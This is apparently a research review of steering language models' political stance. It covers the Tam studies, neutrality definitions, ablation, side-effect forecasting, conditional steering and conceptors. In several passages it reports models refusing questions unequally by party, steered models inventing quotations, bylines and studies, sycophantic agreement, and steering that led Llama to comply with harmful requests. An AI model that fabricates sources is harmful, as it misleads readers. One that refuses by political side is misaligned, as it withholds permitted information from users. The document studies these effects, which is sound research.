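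Tam found no effect on the questions about cars and home energy. The two energy answers are nearly identical. One car answer recommends a Honda CR-V and the other begins with a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Prius, but this difference has no clear political meaning. Tam concludes that the direction affects answers only on culturally loaded subjects.

Five questions are too few to establish such a rule, and there are no unsteered answers for comparison. Two answers might name different cities by chance even without steering. Many unsteered answers to the question would show how unusual each list is.

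Both lists of cities may be accurate, since Tulsa may well be cheap and Austin may well have good music. But one answer lists cities chosen for lifestyle and the other lists cities chosen for cost, and the person asking isn't told that other criteria were possible. Ordinary fact-checking would miss this selective use of evidence.

In the minimum-wage example, the left-steered text cites a study by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, and the right-steered text cites one by the libertarian Cato Institute. Tam does not say whether both studies exist and contain the stated figures. If they do, each text is accurate but one-sided; otherwise, the model invented evidence.

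### Would the model have invented sources anyway?

Tam reports examples but no rate of invention, and does not print unsteered completions next to the steered ones, so readers can't work out how much invention steering adds. One completion suggests that amplifying the party component isn't the only cause. When Tam removed the component instead, the sentence about the Supreme Court still came with an invented byline naming the law professor Jonathan Turley and giving a date and time of day.

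The byline looks like part of a web page from a news site. Several of the steered completions also read like news articles, with phrases such as "says former President Barack Obama". News articles contain a lot of quotations, and a model that continues a sentence as if it were news has to get the quotations from somewhere. Steering could therefore increase the number of inventions just by changing the genre. These made-up figures illustrate this:

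| | Texts with a quotation | Share of these with an invented one | All texts with an invented quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Steered | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Invented quotations are eight times as common after steering, but a text that contains a quotation is no more likely than before to contain an invented one. A study would have to report all three columns to show whether steering changed the genre of the texts or the honesty of their sourcing.

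In the follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the same model 84 prompts without steering, which provides a partial baseline. The published opening of the model's answer on Medicare for All describes a proposed reform and quotes nobody. This supports the view that steering caused the Brooks quotation.

However, the two studies may have presented their prompts differently. In the follow-up, the model begins its answer on Medicare for All with a new sentence. In the first study, every published continuation of an unfinished political sentence picks up where the prompt stops, even when Tam removed the party component. The base model in the follow-up also tends to do this, and its unsteered passage in favour of abortion access included a statistic about counties without a provider. The prompt format may therefore explain some of the change in style.

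In two benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B often made things up without any steering. In *HalluLens* (2025), the Instruct version accepted non-existent things as real in 19.78% of cases on average, ranging from about 4% to 35% across four categories. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models long documents and then asked about non-existent entities. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B made up an answer at least 39.98% of the time under every sampling setting and hardware platform tested.

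These rates depend heavily on the task, and asking about non-existent entities is quite different from asking a model to finish a political sentence, so the baseline has to come from Tam's own prompts. With 150 completions in each group, a rise in invented attributions from 10% to 20% would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to detect. A rise from 10% to 15% would be only 1.3 standard errors, so detecting it would require more completions. The comparison also needs the usual control with random vectors.

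### Inventions can lean left without steering

The baseline also needs to be broken down by political leaning. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) studied fabricated statements by four unsteered models. They had each model answer a question about each of 21,727 US news articles from left, centre and right sources, using only the article's text. A detector then compared every sentence of the answer with the article.

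The article contradicted or did not support 7.8% of the sentences from GPT-4o-mini, 14.1% from Llama 3 8B, 14.2% from Mistral 7B and 21.3% from DeepSeek 7B. Elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control were among the topics with the most such sentences. Tam's prompts cover similar topics, so even an unsteered model could invent more in response to them than it does in general.

Wang and colleagues then used a classifier to label the unsupported sentences as left- or right-leaning. It labelled 67.5% of them left-leaning, and the figure was still 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. They interpret this as a sign that a model drifts left when it stops relying on the article.

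The classifier makes this conclusion uncertain. It has no neutral category, so even a wrong date or place name gets a political label. Wang and colleagues trained it on articles, where it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.74, and then applied it to single sentences. We can work out from the published rates for Llama that the classifier labelled about 67% of the unsupported sentences left-leaning when the article came from the left, and 60% when it came from the right. The small gap could mean that the model shifts left whatever the article's leaning, or that the classifier labels most short sentences left-leaning. Labelling the supported sentences too would help distinguish these explanations.

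Wang and colleagues also found that unsupported sentences were more common when the model was less certain about its next token. They measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The same measure could show how steering leads to inventions. If the invented quotations appear where steering has raised the entropy, the model is probably guessing. If entropy stays low there, the vector may be making one particular name or phrase very likely.

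### Settled facts that divide the parties

No study seems to have tested a politically steered model on settled factual questions that divide people politically, such as whether humans are warming the climate. There is reason to expect errors on such questions, because factual claims and political positions occur together in training text. Steering a model against climate regulation could therefore also make it more likely to deny that the climate is warming.

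The closest steering evidence comes from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, in which Buchan (2026) aimed to stop Llama 3 8B Instruct from agreeing with whatever the user says, rather than to change its political stance. Buchan built the steering vector from the average difference between activations for disagreement and agreement, then tested the model with opposite claims about each topic in separate conversations, for example that the Earth is flat and that the Earth is round.

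At a steering strength of 2, twice the raw vector, the model's agreement with correct statements about settled facts fell by 20%. These included statements that people landed on the moon and that vaccines don't cause autism. Its agreement with the false opposites stayed below 6%, so it had become more inclined to disagree without switching to the false position.

A made-up example shows why the test needs both versions of a claim. If agreement with a true statement falls from 95% to 75%, its log-odds fall by about 1.8. A general push toward "no" would lower the log-odds for the false statement by the same amount:

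| | Agrees with the true statement | Agrees with the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 95% | 5% |
| More disagreement in general | 75% | 0.8% |
| Shift toward the false position | 75% | 25% |

The true statement alone gives the same result in both steered cases. Even with both statements, the 20 answers Buchan collected for each are too few to show a fall from 5% to 0.8%, which may be why the rate for false claims seemed not to change.

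A political vector could do the same damage if it contains an agreement component, and one built from questionnaire answers easily might. Buchan's results also suggest that steering changes a model's opinions more easily than its answers about facts. On topics where the unsteered model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, steering cut agreement by 89%. It cut agreement with correct facts by only 14%, from a similar starting rate. A weak political vector might therefore change a model's position on carbon taxes without changing its answer on whether the climate is warming.

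Giving a model a political stance through fine-tuning or prompting, rather than steering, can make it less accurate. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) tested models that were either fine-tuned or told to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. The test used 259 TruthfulQA questions, 90 on politically sensitive subjects and 169 on political knowledge. Right-wing role-play lowered accuracy on the sensitive questions, especially those about religion and conspiracies. Fine-tuning toward the right tended to lower it further, with the largest drop in Mistral 7B.

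Neither result applies directly to steering. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may give a false answer because the role calls for it, but answer correctly outside it. The fine-tuned Mistral had also lost general ability. Its accuracy on logic questions fell from 50.6% to 26.6%, about the same as guessing among four options. Korver and colleagues suspect the training data, which came from social media posts that nobody had checked for accuracy. Left-wing fine-tuning improved the answers to the sensitive questions, so a political stance doesn't always make a model less accurate.

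Prompts and additional training that make a model more persuasive can also make its claims less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, after checking 466,769 claims that 19 models had made about political issues. The persuasive models relied on supplying a lot of information, and each specific claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, a text with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one error.

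The steered completions that Tam published contain many names, percentages and dollar amounts, so errors per claim and errors per text could differ greatly for the same vector. A study of false claims should report both. TruthfulQA has some suitable questions, such as which country Barack Obama was born in. The test would also need facts that conflict with beliefs held by parts of the left, such as the safety of approved genetically modified food. If a test covers only misconceptions common on the right, steering left could raise the score without making the model more accurate in general.

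## Can steering make a model politically neutral?

Because most models start left of centre, some researchers use steering to remove a slant instead of adding one. Whether this works depends on what counts as neutral. Studies of steering use the word for at least three aims:

| Aim | Reply to "Should taxes on the rich rise?" | Vector it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to take a side | "I don't take positions on this" | From answers that take either side to answers that decline |
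| Presenting both sides | The main arguments for and against | From one-sided answers to balanced ones |
| Scoring at the midpoint | Any reply, as long as the whole test averages zero | From left to right, at a strength matched to the model's starting position |

A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. If it answers five policy questions from the far left and five from the far right, its average position is zero, but it takes a side every time. If it declines all ten, it takes no side but tells the user nothing. A model that presents both sides whenever it can may still score left on the Political Compass Test (PCT), which has no neutral option.

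The aims also correspond to different directions in activation space. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and left-leaning answers averaged (−1, 0), right-leaning answers (1, 0) and balanced answers (0, 1). The vector from left to right is then (2, 0). Adding half of it to a left-leaning answer gives (0, 0), which is midway between the sides, but the second number, which marks balance, is still 0. The vector from left-leaning to balanced answers is (1, 1). It turns a left-leaning answer into a balanced one, but it turns a right-leaning answer into (2, 1), which is further right than before. A vector for balance therefore needs one-sided examples from both left and right.

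### Is any of these really neutral?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality doesn't exist, because moderate views are themselves political positions and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They treat refusing to answer and presenting all reasonable views as approximations of neutrality, each with its own drawbacks.

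A refusal is easy to understand and avoids slanted content, but it can withhold useful information, such as what rights a minority group has. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. These answers also get long, and weakly supported views can look as credible as well-supported ones. A model might instead avoid the question by stating a related fact. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model could give the current share, but some readers would take that as an endorsement.

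In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political test is neutral. They propose asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They first look for answers where any alternative with more approval from one side has less from the other. Among these, the most neutral is the one whose approval ratings from the two sides are closest to equal. A refusal may have no slant and still fail this test, because both sides may dislike it.

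The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers from 2025 and 2026 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came out as the most neutral. On average, approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and was less than 10% below people's approval of answers that argued for their own side.

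GPT 5.4 wrote the balanced answers from a prompt, without steering, so steering would be worthwhile only if it worked better than a simple instruction. The result also applies only to disagreements about values, because Stray and colleagues excluded purely factual disputes. On a factual question such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space is misleading.

### Steering from Democrat to independent

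In 2024, Potter and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and 70B more neutral. Their vector came from 530 prompts that contrasted a typical Democrat with a politically independent person or candidate. The published answers changed as follows:

| Model | Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Tax the rich to provide for the poor | Agrees and gives reasons | "Neither", since both sides have valid arguments |
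| 8B | Positive effects of Trump's immigration enforcement | Declines to answer | Lists positive and negative effects |
| 8B | Positive effects of Biden's immigration enforcement | Notes the controversy, then lists positive effects | Lists positive effects and criticisms |
| 8B | Vote for Biden or Trump | Biden | Neither |
| 70B | Punishment matters more than rehabilitation | Strongly disagrees | "Neither", as the most neutral option |
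| 70B | Vote for Biden or Trump | Biden | Whoever has the most coherent policies |

The same vector made the models decline to take a side on some prompts and present both sides on others. Which one happened seems to depend on the prompt's format. When the prompt included "Neither" as an option, the steered models chose it or declined to take a stance. When asked for an explanation, the 8B model gave arguments for and against. The effect could be quite different on a test without a "Neither" option.

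The question about Trump's policies is the most useful example, because the model declined to answer it until it was steered. Unequal refusals are a form of bias. Across 18 unsteered models, Potter and colleagues found refusal rates of 35.6% for questions about negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% for those about Trump's. For positive effects, the rates were 15.8% for Biden and 21.0% for Trump. Steering that evens out such refusals makes the model fairer even if no answer becomes more moderate.

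Balance can also conflict with what the user asked for. Both immigration questions asked only for positive effects, so the steered answers are more balanced but contain material the user didn't request.

These are selected examples, and the researchers leave a systematic comparison to future work. All the clear political positions in the unsteered answers were on the left, so the examples don't show what the vector would do to a right-leaning answer. It might push such an answer further right, based on the two-number calculation above. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's neutrality feature, which moved answers to the right in a model that started on the left.

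Potter and colleagues also question whether users want neutral models, because some participants in their conversation experiment asked for an AI with opinions. The small loss of approval that Stray and colleagues measured suggests most people would accept balanced answers, although rating a single answer is different from choosing a model to talk to every day.

### Steering toward the midpoint of a test

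In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem tried to steer two 2023 models, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, towards the political midpoint. They turned the PCT's statements into pairs of prompts with opposing views, then trained a logistic regression at each of five layers to tell the two sides apart.

They kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. This rule may have excluded many pairs that take opposite positions on the same subject. For example, "Rent control should be extended" and "Rent control should be abolished" share most of their words and would usually get similar embeddings. Pairs with very low similarity are more likely to be about different subjects, so the steering vectors may partly encode topic.

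The researchers compared two ways of using the five vectors. One was to add a single layer's vector at that layer. The other was to average all five, weighted by quality, and add this ensemble vector at all five layers. Measured bias fell by the following amounts in English:

| Method | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Single vector | Less than 5% | Up to 30%, at layer 16 |
| Ensemble | About 50% | Less than 5% |

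Both methods worked best at a strength of 1 and less well above it. The ensemble made five additions per step instead of one, so its advantage on the social axis could come from a larger total push, though that wouldn't explain why it did so poorly on the economic axis.

The main problem is the measure of bias, which counts words from two lists. If an answer contains n₊ words from one side's list and n₋ from the other's, its score is

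(n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

"Equality" is on the progressive list and "moral" is on the conservative one, so "Equality is a moral duty" scores 0, although most readers would call it progressive. An answer with only one listed word scores +1 or −1, the most extreme scores. An answer with no listed words also scores 0, so steering can reduce measured bias by making the model use fewer political words.

The quality score starts at 1 and loses points if an answer is under 10 words or over 200, repeats too many words, or contains no grammatical sentence. The upper length limit can't have mattered, because the researchers stopped every answer at 100 tokens. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is relevant or true, so a fluent paragraph about the weather would get a perfect quality score and a bias score of 0.

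Steering sometimes lowered quality even on this lenient measure. Scores in Urdu and Punjabi were generally around 0.85 to 0.9, but the ensemble reduced them on Punjabi economic prompts. Mistral's answers also got worse with the ensemble. Nadeem and colleagues think sparse vocabulary probably caused the drop in Punjabi.

They also report scores in Urdu before and after steering:

| Model | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
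|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

The word-count formula can't produce scores above 1, so they probably come from a separate classifier that rates answers from −10 for strong disagreement to 10 for strong agreement. On that scale, all the starting scores are fairly close to the middle.

The two models also moved in opposite directions, which is odd. The published method points every vector toward the same political side and adds it with a positive sign, so it should push both models the same way. Either the researchers chose the sign separately for each model, or steering weakened the models' positions without shifting them toward the other side. Only the first would be a political correction. The researchers acknowledge that word lists can miss subtle slant and recommend human evaluation.

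### Removing the party direction

Ablation might seem a more direct way to make a model neutral, because it removes the party component instead of adding a counterweight. Tam tried this at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same unfinished sentences as for left and right steering. The published completions varied a lot:

| Prompt | Completion after ablation | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|
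| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate, followed by facts about his career | None |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Help low-income workers but raise costs and risk some jobs | Balanced |
| Medicare for All would | Be a step back for patient care and doctors' autonomy | Conservative |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Lead to a public health crisis | Left |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for American democracy | Disputed |

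Tam counts the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning, but opposition to enlarging the court is more common among Republicans. The Sanders sentence may have come out neutral because it has an obvious factual ending, that he represents Vermont. The other sentences are about what a policy would do, so completing them requires a prediction or a judgement.

Tam suggests three reasons why some slant remained, and more than one could apply:

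- The model may lean left throughout its weights, because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Removing one direction can't remove a lean that was never concentrated there.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, so that removing the main one leaves the others.
- Later layers may rebuild the party signal from other information that the activation still contains.

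A general left lean would fit the Obamacare completion but not the one on Medicare for All. The other two explanations allow for slant in either direction, and a researcher could test them. If partisanship has several dimensions, a new probe trained at layer 18 after the ablation should still identify the party. If later layers rebuild the signal, probes should do poorly just after the ablation and better at those later layers.

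The ablation may also have been too small to have much effect. The 84 unfinished sentences in Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*, had an average component of 0.169 along the party direction, while activations at layer 18 have a length of roughly 18. Removing such a component changes the activation by about 1%, compared with at least 15% when Tam steered left or right. If the sentences in the first study had similar components, the ablated completions in the table may be close to what the model would have written without steering. Printing the unsteered completions next to them would show whether they are.

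### Balanced text from a model with partisan directions

The follow-up is about getting a model to present both sides, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already did on all 84 sentences without steering. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice tests, which don't let a model answer that there are arguments on both sides.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because other studies found a political lean in free text. Potter and colleagues measured the unequal refusals with open questions. Stray and colleagues found that, for GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models but not for Grok, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the usual open-ended answers more than people on the conservative side did.

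The balanced sentences also show that zero on the party direction is not a neutral point, since they score on the Republican side on average. About two thirds of this average score is a constant from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Tam used to break it down. The feature that contributes most, about 0.03, responds to formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets. Moving the score to zero could therefore change the formatting without making the text more neutral.

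The steering experiment in the same study, with 360 outputs each from the Instruct model and the base model, tested whether steering could break through the balanced style. Besides the probe direction, Tam used two SAE features for political content (attacks on the Biden administration and progressive advocacy) and three for styles of writing. These are some of the results at a strength of 6:

| Feature | Prompt | Base model | Instruct model |
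|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Biden | DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) programs in the federal government are | A joke, and really about race | Designed to promote diversity and respect |
| Progressive advocacy | The same | A moral imperative and a strategic necessity | Designed to address historical barriers |
| Progressive advocacy | Abortion access in America should be | A right that only some people can afford to use | A complex issue with various perspectives |
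| Attacks on Biden | The best way to cook a steak is | Cooking advice | Cooking advice |

Tam takes this as evidence that alignment training has cut the link between the partisan directions and the text. Tam suggests that signs of the user's politics could restore this link as they build up over a conversation.

The examples are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Even without steering, the base model generated text calling DEI programs a good idea and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The two progressive completions are therefore close to its usual answers, and only the attack on DEI programs is a clear reversal.

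Tam also notes that steering changed the party score by the same amount in both models. Adding the same vector has this effect in any model, so the equal changes don't show that the two models processed the steering the same way.

At a strength of 6, the features also changed the party score by at most 1.46, while the probe direction changed it by 12. The published examples include no text from steering with the probe direction, but in the first study that direction reversed some of the Instruct model's answers. Alignment training may therefore block these features without blocking partisan steering in general. The two studies also used different prompt formats, which could explain part of the difference.

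### How an average can hide the wrong change

Work on social bias also suggests that steering affects trained chat models differently from base models. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes.

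Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few shared directions. A vector for one behaviour would then overlap with vectors for many other behaviours. This would matter for political steering because nearly all the models people talk to are fine-tuned.

An average bias score can miss this problem. Suppose the score is the share of stereotyped outputs among those that either follow or contradict a stereotype, so that 50% counts as unbiased. In this made-up example, two kinds of steering get the same perfect score:

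| | Stereotyped | Contradicts the stereotype | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| Intended change | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong change | 48% | 48% | 4% | 50% |

In the last row, the model produces as many stereotypes as before. The score improves only because outputs that contradict the stereotype have replaced unrelated ones.

Published averages can't distinguish the two cases without a breakdown of which answers changed. For example, *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025), whose ensemble method Nadeem and colleagues adapted for politics, reports average improvements of 12.8% on BBQ and 1% on StereoSet, both tests of stereotypes.

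For politics, the columns of the table represent left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers. The wrong change then brings the model exactly to the midpoint but cuts its balanced answers from 20% to 4%. This would achieve a test score of zero but fail the goal of having the model present both sides. A study of neutrality should therefore report the shares of left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced, declined and off-topic answers separately, before and after steering.

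## Can the stance be moved with fewer side effects?

Someone who wants to change a model's politics with fewer side effects can try forecasting what a steering vector will do and dropping it if the forecast looks bad, replacing the vector with a more precise steering method, or writing a prompt instead of steering. Most of the evidence on forecasting concerns non-political behaviour, while the tests of newer steering methods and of prompts include political answers.

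### Side effects in text that is still fluent

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to refusing risky requests, but none are political. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in Gemma 3 4B and 12B (2025) and Qwen2.5 7B (2024). Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour.

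The researchers steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The side effect of one vector on another behaviour is the slope of that behaviour's score against steering strength. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

Choosing a steering strength that keeps the text coherent doesn't prevent side effects. The experiments only used strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20% and didn't make the answers too repetitive, but each vector still changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test.

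Many vectors made the answers either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Political vectors may also change how elaborate the answers are. Kim and colleagues' models wrote much longer essays on some issues when steered to the left, so a difference in how well left- and right-steered answers explain a policy could come from elaboration rather than ideology.

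### Why comparing vectors is not enough

A quick way to look for side effects is to calculate the cosine similarity between a new vector and vectors for behaviours that should stay the same. If similar vectors had similar effects, a political vector at right angles to the refusal direction would not affect refusal.

Cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly in the 67-behaviour study, explaining 19% of their variation in Qwen2.5 7B, 6% in Gemma 3 4B and 1% in Gemma 3 12B. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but the best version differed between models, so a researcher could choose it only after measuring the side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction correlated slightly negatively with the actual change in refusal in all three models, but none of these correlations was clearly different from zero.

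Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours the researcher steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each vector clearly affected the other behaviour, 18 to 26% showed opposite effects like these. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these opposite effects.

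### Forecasting from unsteered answers

The study's own forecasting method follows the vector through the model. It needs a probe r for the behaviour that might change and a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers after the steered layer. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, W goes from layer 16 to layer 20. The researchers fitted both to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The predicted effect of a vector v is

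r·(Wv)

A made-up example shows how this can predict opposite effects. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The vector and probe for brevity are both (1, 0), and those for confidence are both (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. The layers between steering and probing turn (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.3, 0.9). Steering for brevity then raises the confidence score by 0.5, while steering for confidence lowers the brevity score by 0.3.

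The researchers tested the method on vectors whose side effects they had left out when tuning it. They used only the behaviours that their probes could detect well, and compared the predicted and measured order of the side effects. The table gives the average rank correlations:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast through the layers | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
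| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector already tested | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast predicts side effects better than cosine similarity does, but it is far from the limit. Copying the side effects measured for an earlier vector works even better, but this requires having already measured the side effects of many vectors in the same model.

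Among the 10% of side effects that the new method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right for 66 to 75% of its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear. The main evidence for the new method is therefore that it ranks the whole set of side effects better than cosine similarity does.

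It is less useful for finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours with the largest predicted changes for each vector, only 25 to 34% were among the largest measured effects. Picking the behaviours that move most under other vectors instead raised this share to 42 to 54%. Some behaviours are easy to move, so it makes sense to test those first whatever the vector represents.

The scores also depend on the judge model. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours. A second judge model's scores agreed well with the first's, but both models could share the same mistakes.

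The formula can take a political vector as v without modification. With probes for refusal, naming sources and admitting uncertainty, the forecast would indicate which way each of these might move when the model is steered left or right. With a probe for political stance as r, the formula could predict whether a vector for brevity also moves the model's politics. Both forecasts would still need to be tested with real steering, because nobody has checked the method's accuracy on political behaviour.

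### When steering for something else changes political answers

Steering a model for another purpose can also shift its political stance. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models from 2024: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias, then measured the effects on 17 datasets. One of these, TwinViews, pairs left-leaning opinions with right-leaning ones. The model picks one from each pair, and the score is the share of left-leaning choices.

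Steering against one type of hallucination, in which the answer contradicts a text in the prompt, made Gemma 2 2B choose more left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning ones. Both models hallucinated less. A developer who tested only for hallucinations would have missed the political change, and one who checked only Gemma's politics would have expected Llama to move left too.

The models often answered the TwinViews questions with something other than the permitted options, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two option letters instead of reading the answers. This gives a result for every question but hides refusals, so it shows which opinion is more probable but not how often the model would state one.

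Their overall measure of side effects is

√[(1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²]

taken over the n datasets that the researchers weren't trying to change. A move of 10 points to the left counts as much as a move of 10 points to the right, because of the squaring. The measure also can't show where the damage is. If one of four datasets changes by 10 points and the others stay the same, the result is 5, the same as if all four change by 5. General reasoning was stable by this measure, with changes below 2%. Social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the category that includes politics and morality changed most.

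### Limiting where the vector acts

Siu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these side effects. Their standard procedure rejects any vector that changes the model's answers to ordinary instructions too much. It compares the next-token probabilities before steering, p, with those after steering, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q)

and rejects the vector if the average exceeds 0.1. To get a sense of this limit, suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". A change from 50% "yes" to 70% gives a divergence of about 0.09 and passes. The test therefore allows quite noticeable changes, but dropping it often more than doubled the side effects.

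The other approach, conditional steering, adds the vector only when the prompt looks like the kind it is meant for. The program compares the activations with a condition vector and steers if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. When the target was compliance with harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as steering every prompt and had fewer side effects. It did poorly for social bias, probably because questions about bias look a lot like ordinary instructions, so the program steered too often.

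Conditional steering also had serious side effects in one case. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered this way against hallucinations that contradict the prompt, it began to comply with some harmful requests, agreed more with explicitly biased statements and did worse on moral questions.

For politics, the condition could be that the user asks about a policy. The vector would then not affect answers about school mathematics or recipes. The condition would do little to prevent invented quotations, or to stop an abortion vector from shifting the model's stance on immigration, because those side effects occur in answers to policy questions, which would still be steered.

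### From a line to a region: conceptors

A steering vector represents a concept as one direction. If political leaning spans several directions, a single vector misses part of it, and steering strongly enough to compensate can damage the model's output. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector with a matrix called a conceptor, which keeps the parts of an activation that lie in directions typical of political text and shrinks the rest.

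The method starts with activations x₁ … x_N from 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning sentences and calculates

R = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

which records how much energy the activations have in each direction. The conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and a is the aperture, a setting that controls how much the conceptor keeps. In a direction with energy s, C multiplies the activation by

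s / (s + a⁻²)

This factor is close to 1 where s is large and close to 0 where it is small.

Suppose there are three directions with energies 4, 1 and 0.01, and a is 1. The factors are 0.8, 0.5 and about 0.01, so C turns the activation (1, 2, 2) into (0.8, 1, 0.02). The program can then mix this result with the original activation h,

(1 − β)h + βCh

where β is the steering strength. At β = 0.4 the activation becomes (0.92, 1.6, 1.21), which still contains much of the third number. Alternatively, the program can replace h with βCh. At β = 2 this gives (1.6, 2, 0.04), and whatever the third number represented is almost gone.

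Mixing cannot make an activation longer, because all the factors lie between 0 and 1. This may explain why it rarely broke the text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as broken if its answers were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones, since a model stuck in a loop usually writes until it reaches the length limit. By this rule, 13% of the settings with mixing were broken, compared with 38% of those with replacement.

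Two methods that add a vector failed in 30% and 58% of settings, but these percentages depend on the steering strengths tested. The method that failed in 58% adds the average activation itself, multiplied by up to 5, which is a very large change. The rule for detecting failures also misses broken answers that are short.

### What conceptors did to political answers

The main test used 500 new prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two models from 2024. A classifier scored each answer's politics, and the win ratio is the share of prompts on which the steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one. A method with no effect should get about 0.50:

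| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Adding the average activation of political text | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Adding the difference between political and random text | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.022. The 2B model's result is therefore only 1.3 standard errors above 0.50 and could easily be chance, while the 9B model's result is clearly above 0.50.

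Earlier tests on 50 prompts looked much better, with a best political win ratio of 0.74 in the 2B model, but they compared a very large number of settings. With 50 prompts the standard error is 0.07, so the best of 100 settings with no effect would reach about 0.68 by luck if their results were independent. The 500-prompt figures are more reliable.

The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, contrastive activation addition. A political steering vector normally contains the difference between left- and right-leaning text, but neither of the other two methods uses that difference. The results therefore show only that conceptors did better than two vectors for political text in general.

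The conceptor doesn't choose a side either. The researchers pool the left- and right-leaning sentences before calculating R, so swapping the labels would give exactly the same matrix. A test with 300 multiple-choice questions shows the consequence. Each question had a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option and two neutral ones. Gemma 2 2B answered them with and without the instruction "You are a republican":

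| Condition | Left | Right | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Conceptor | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Republican instruction | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Republican instruction and conceptor | 54% | 46% | 0% |

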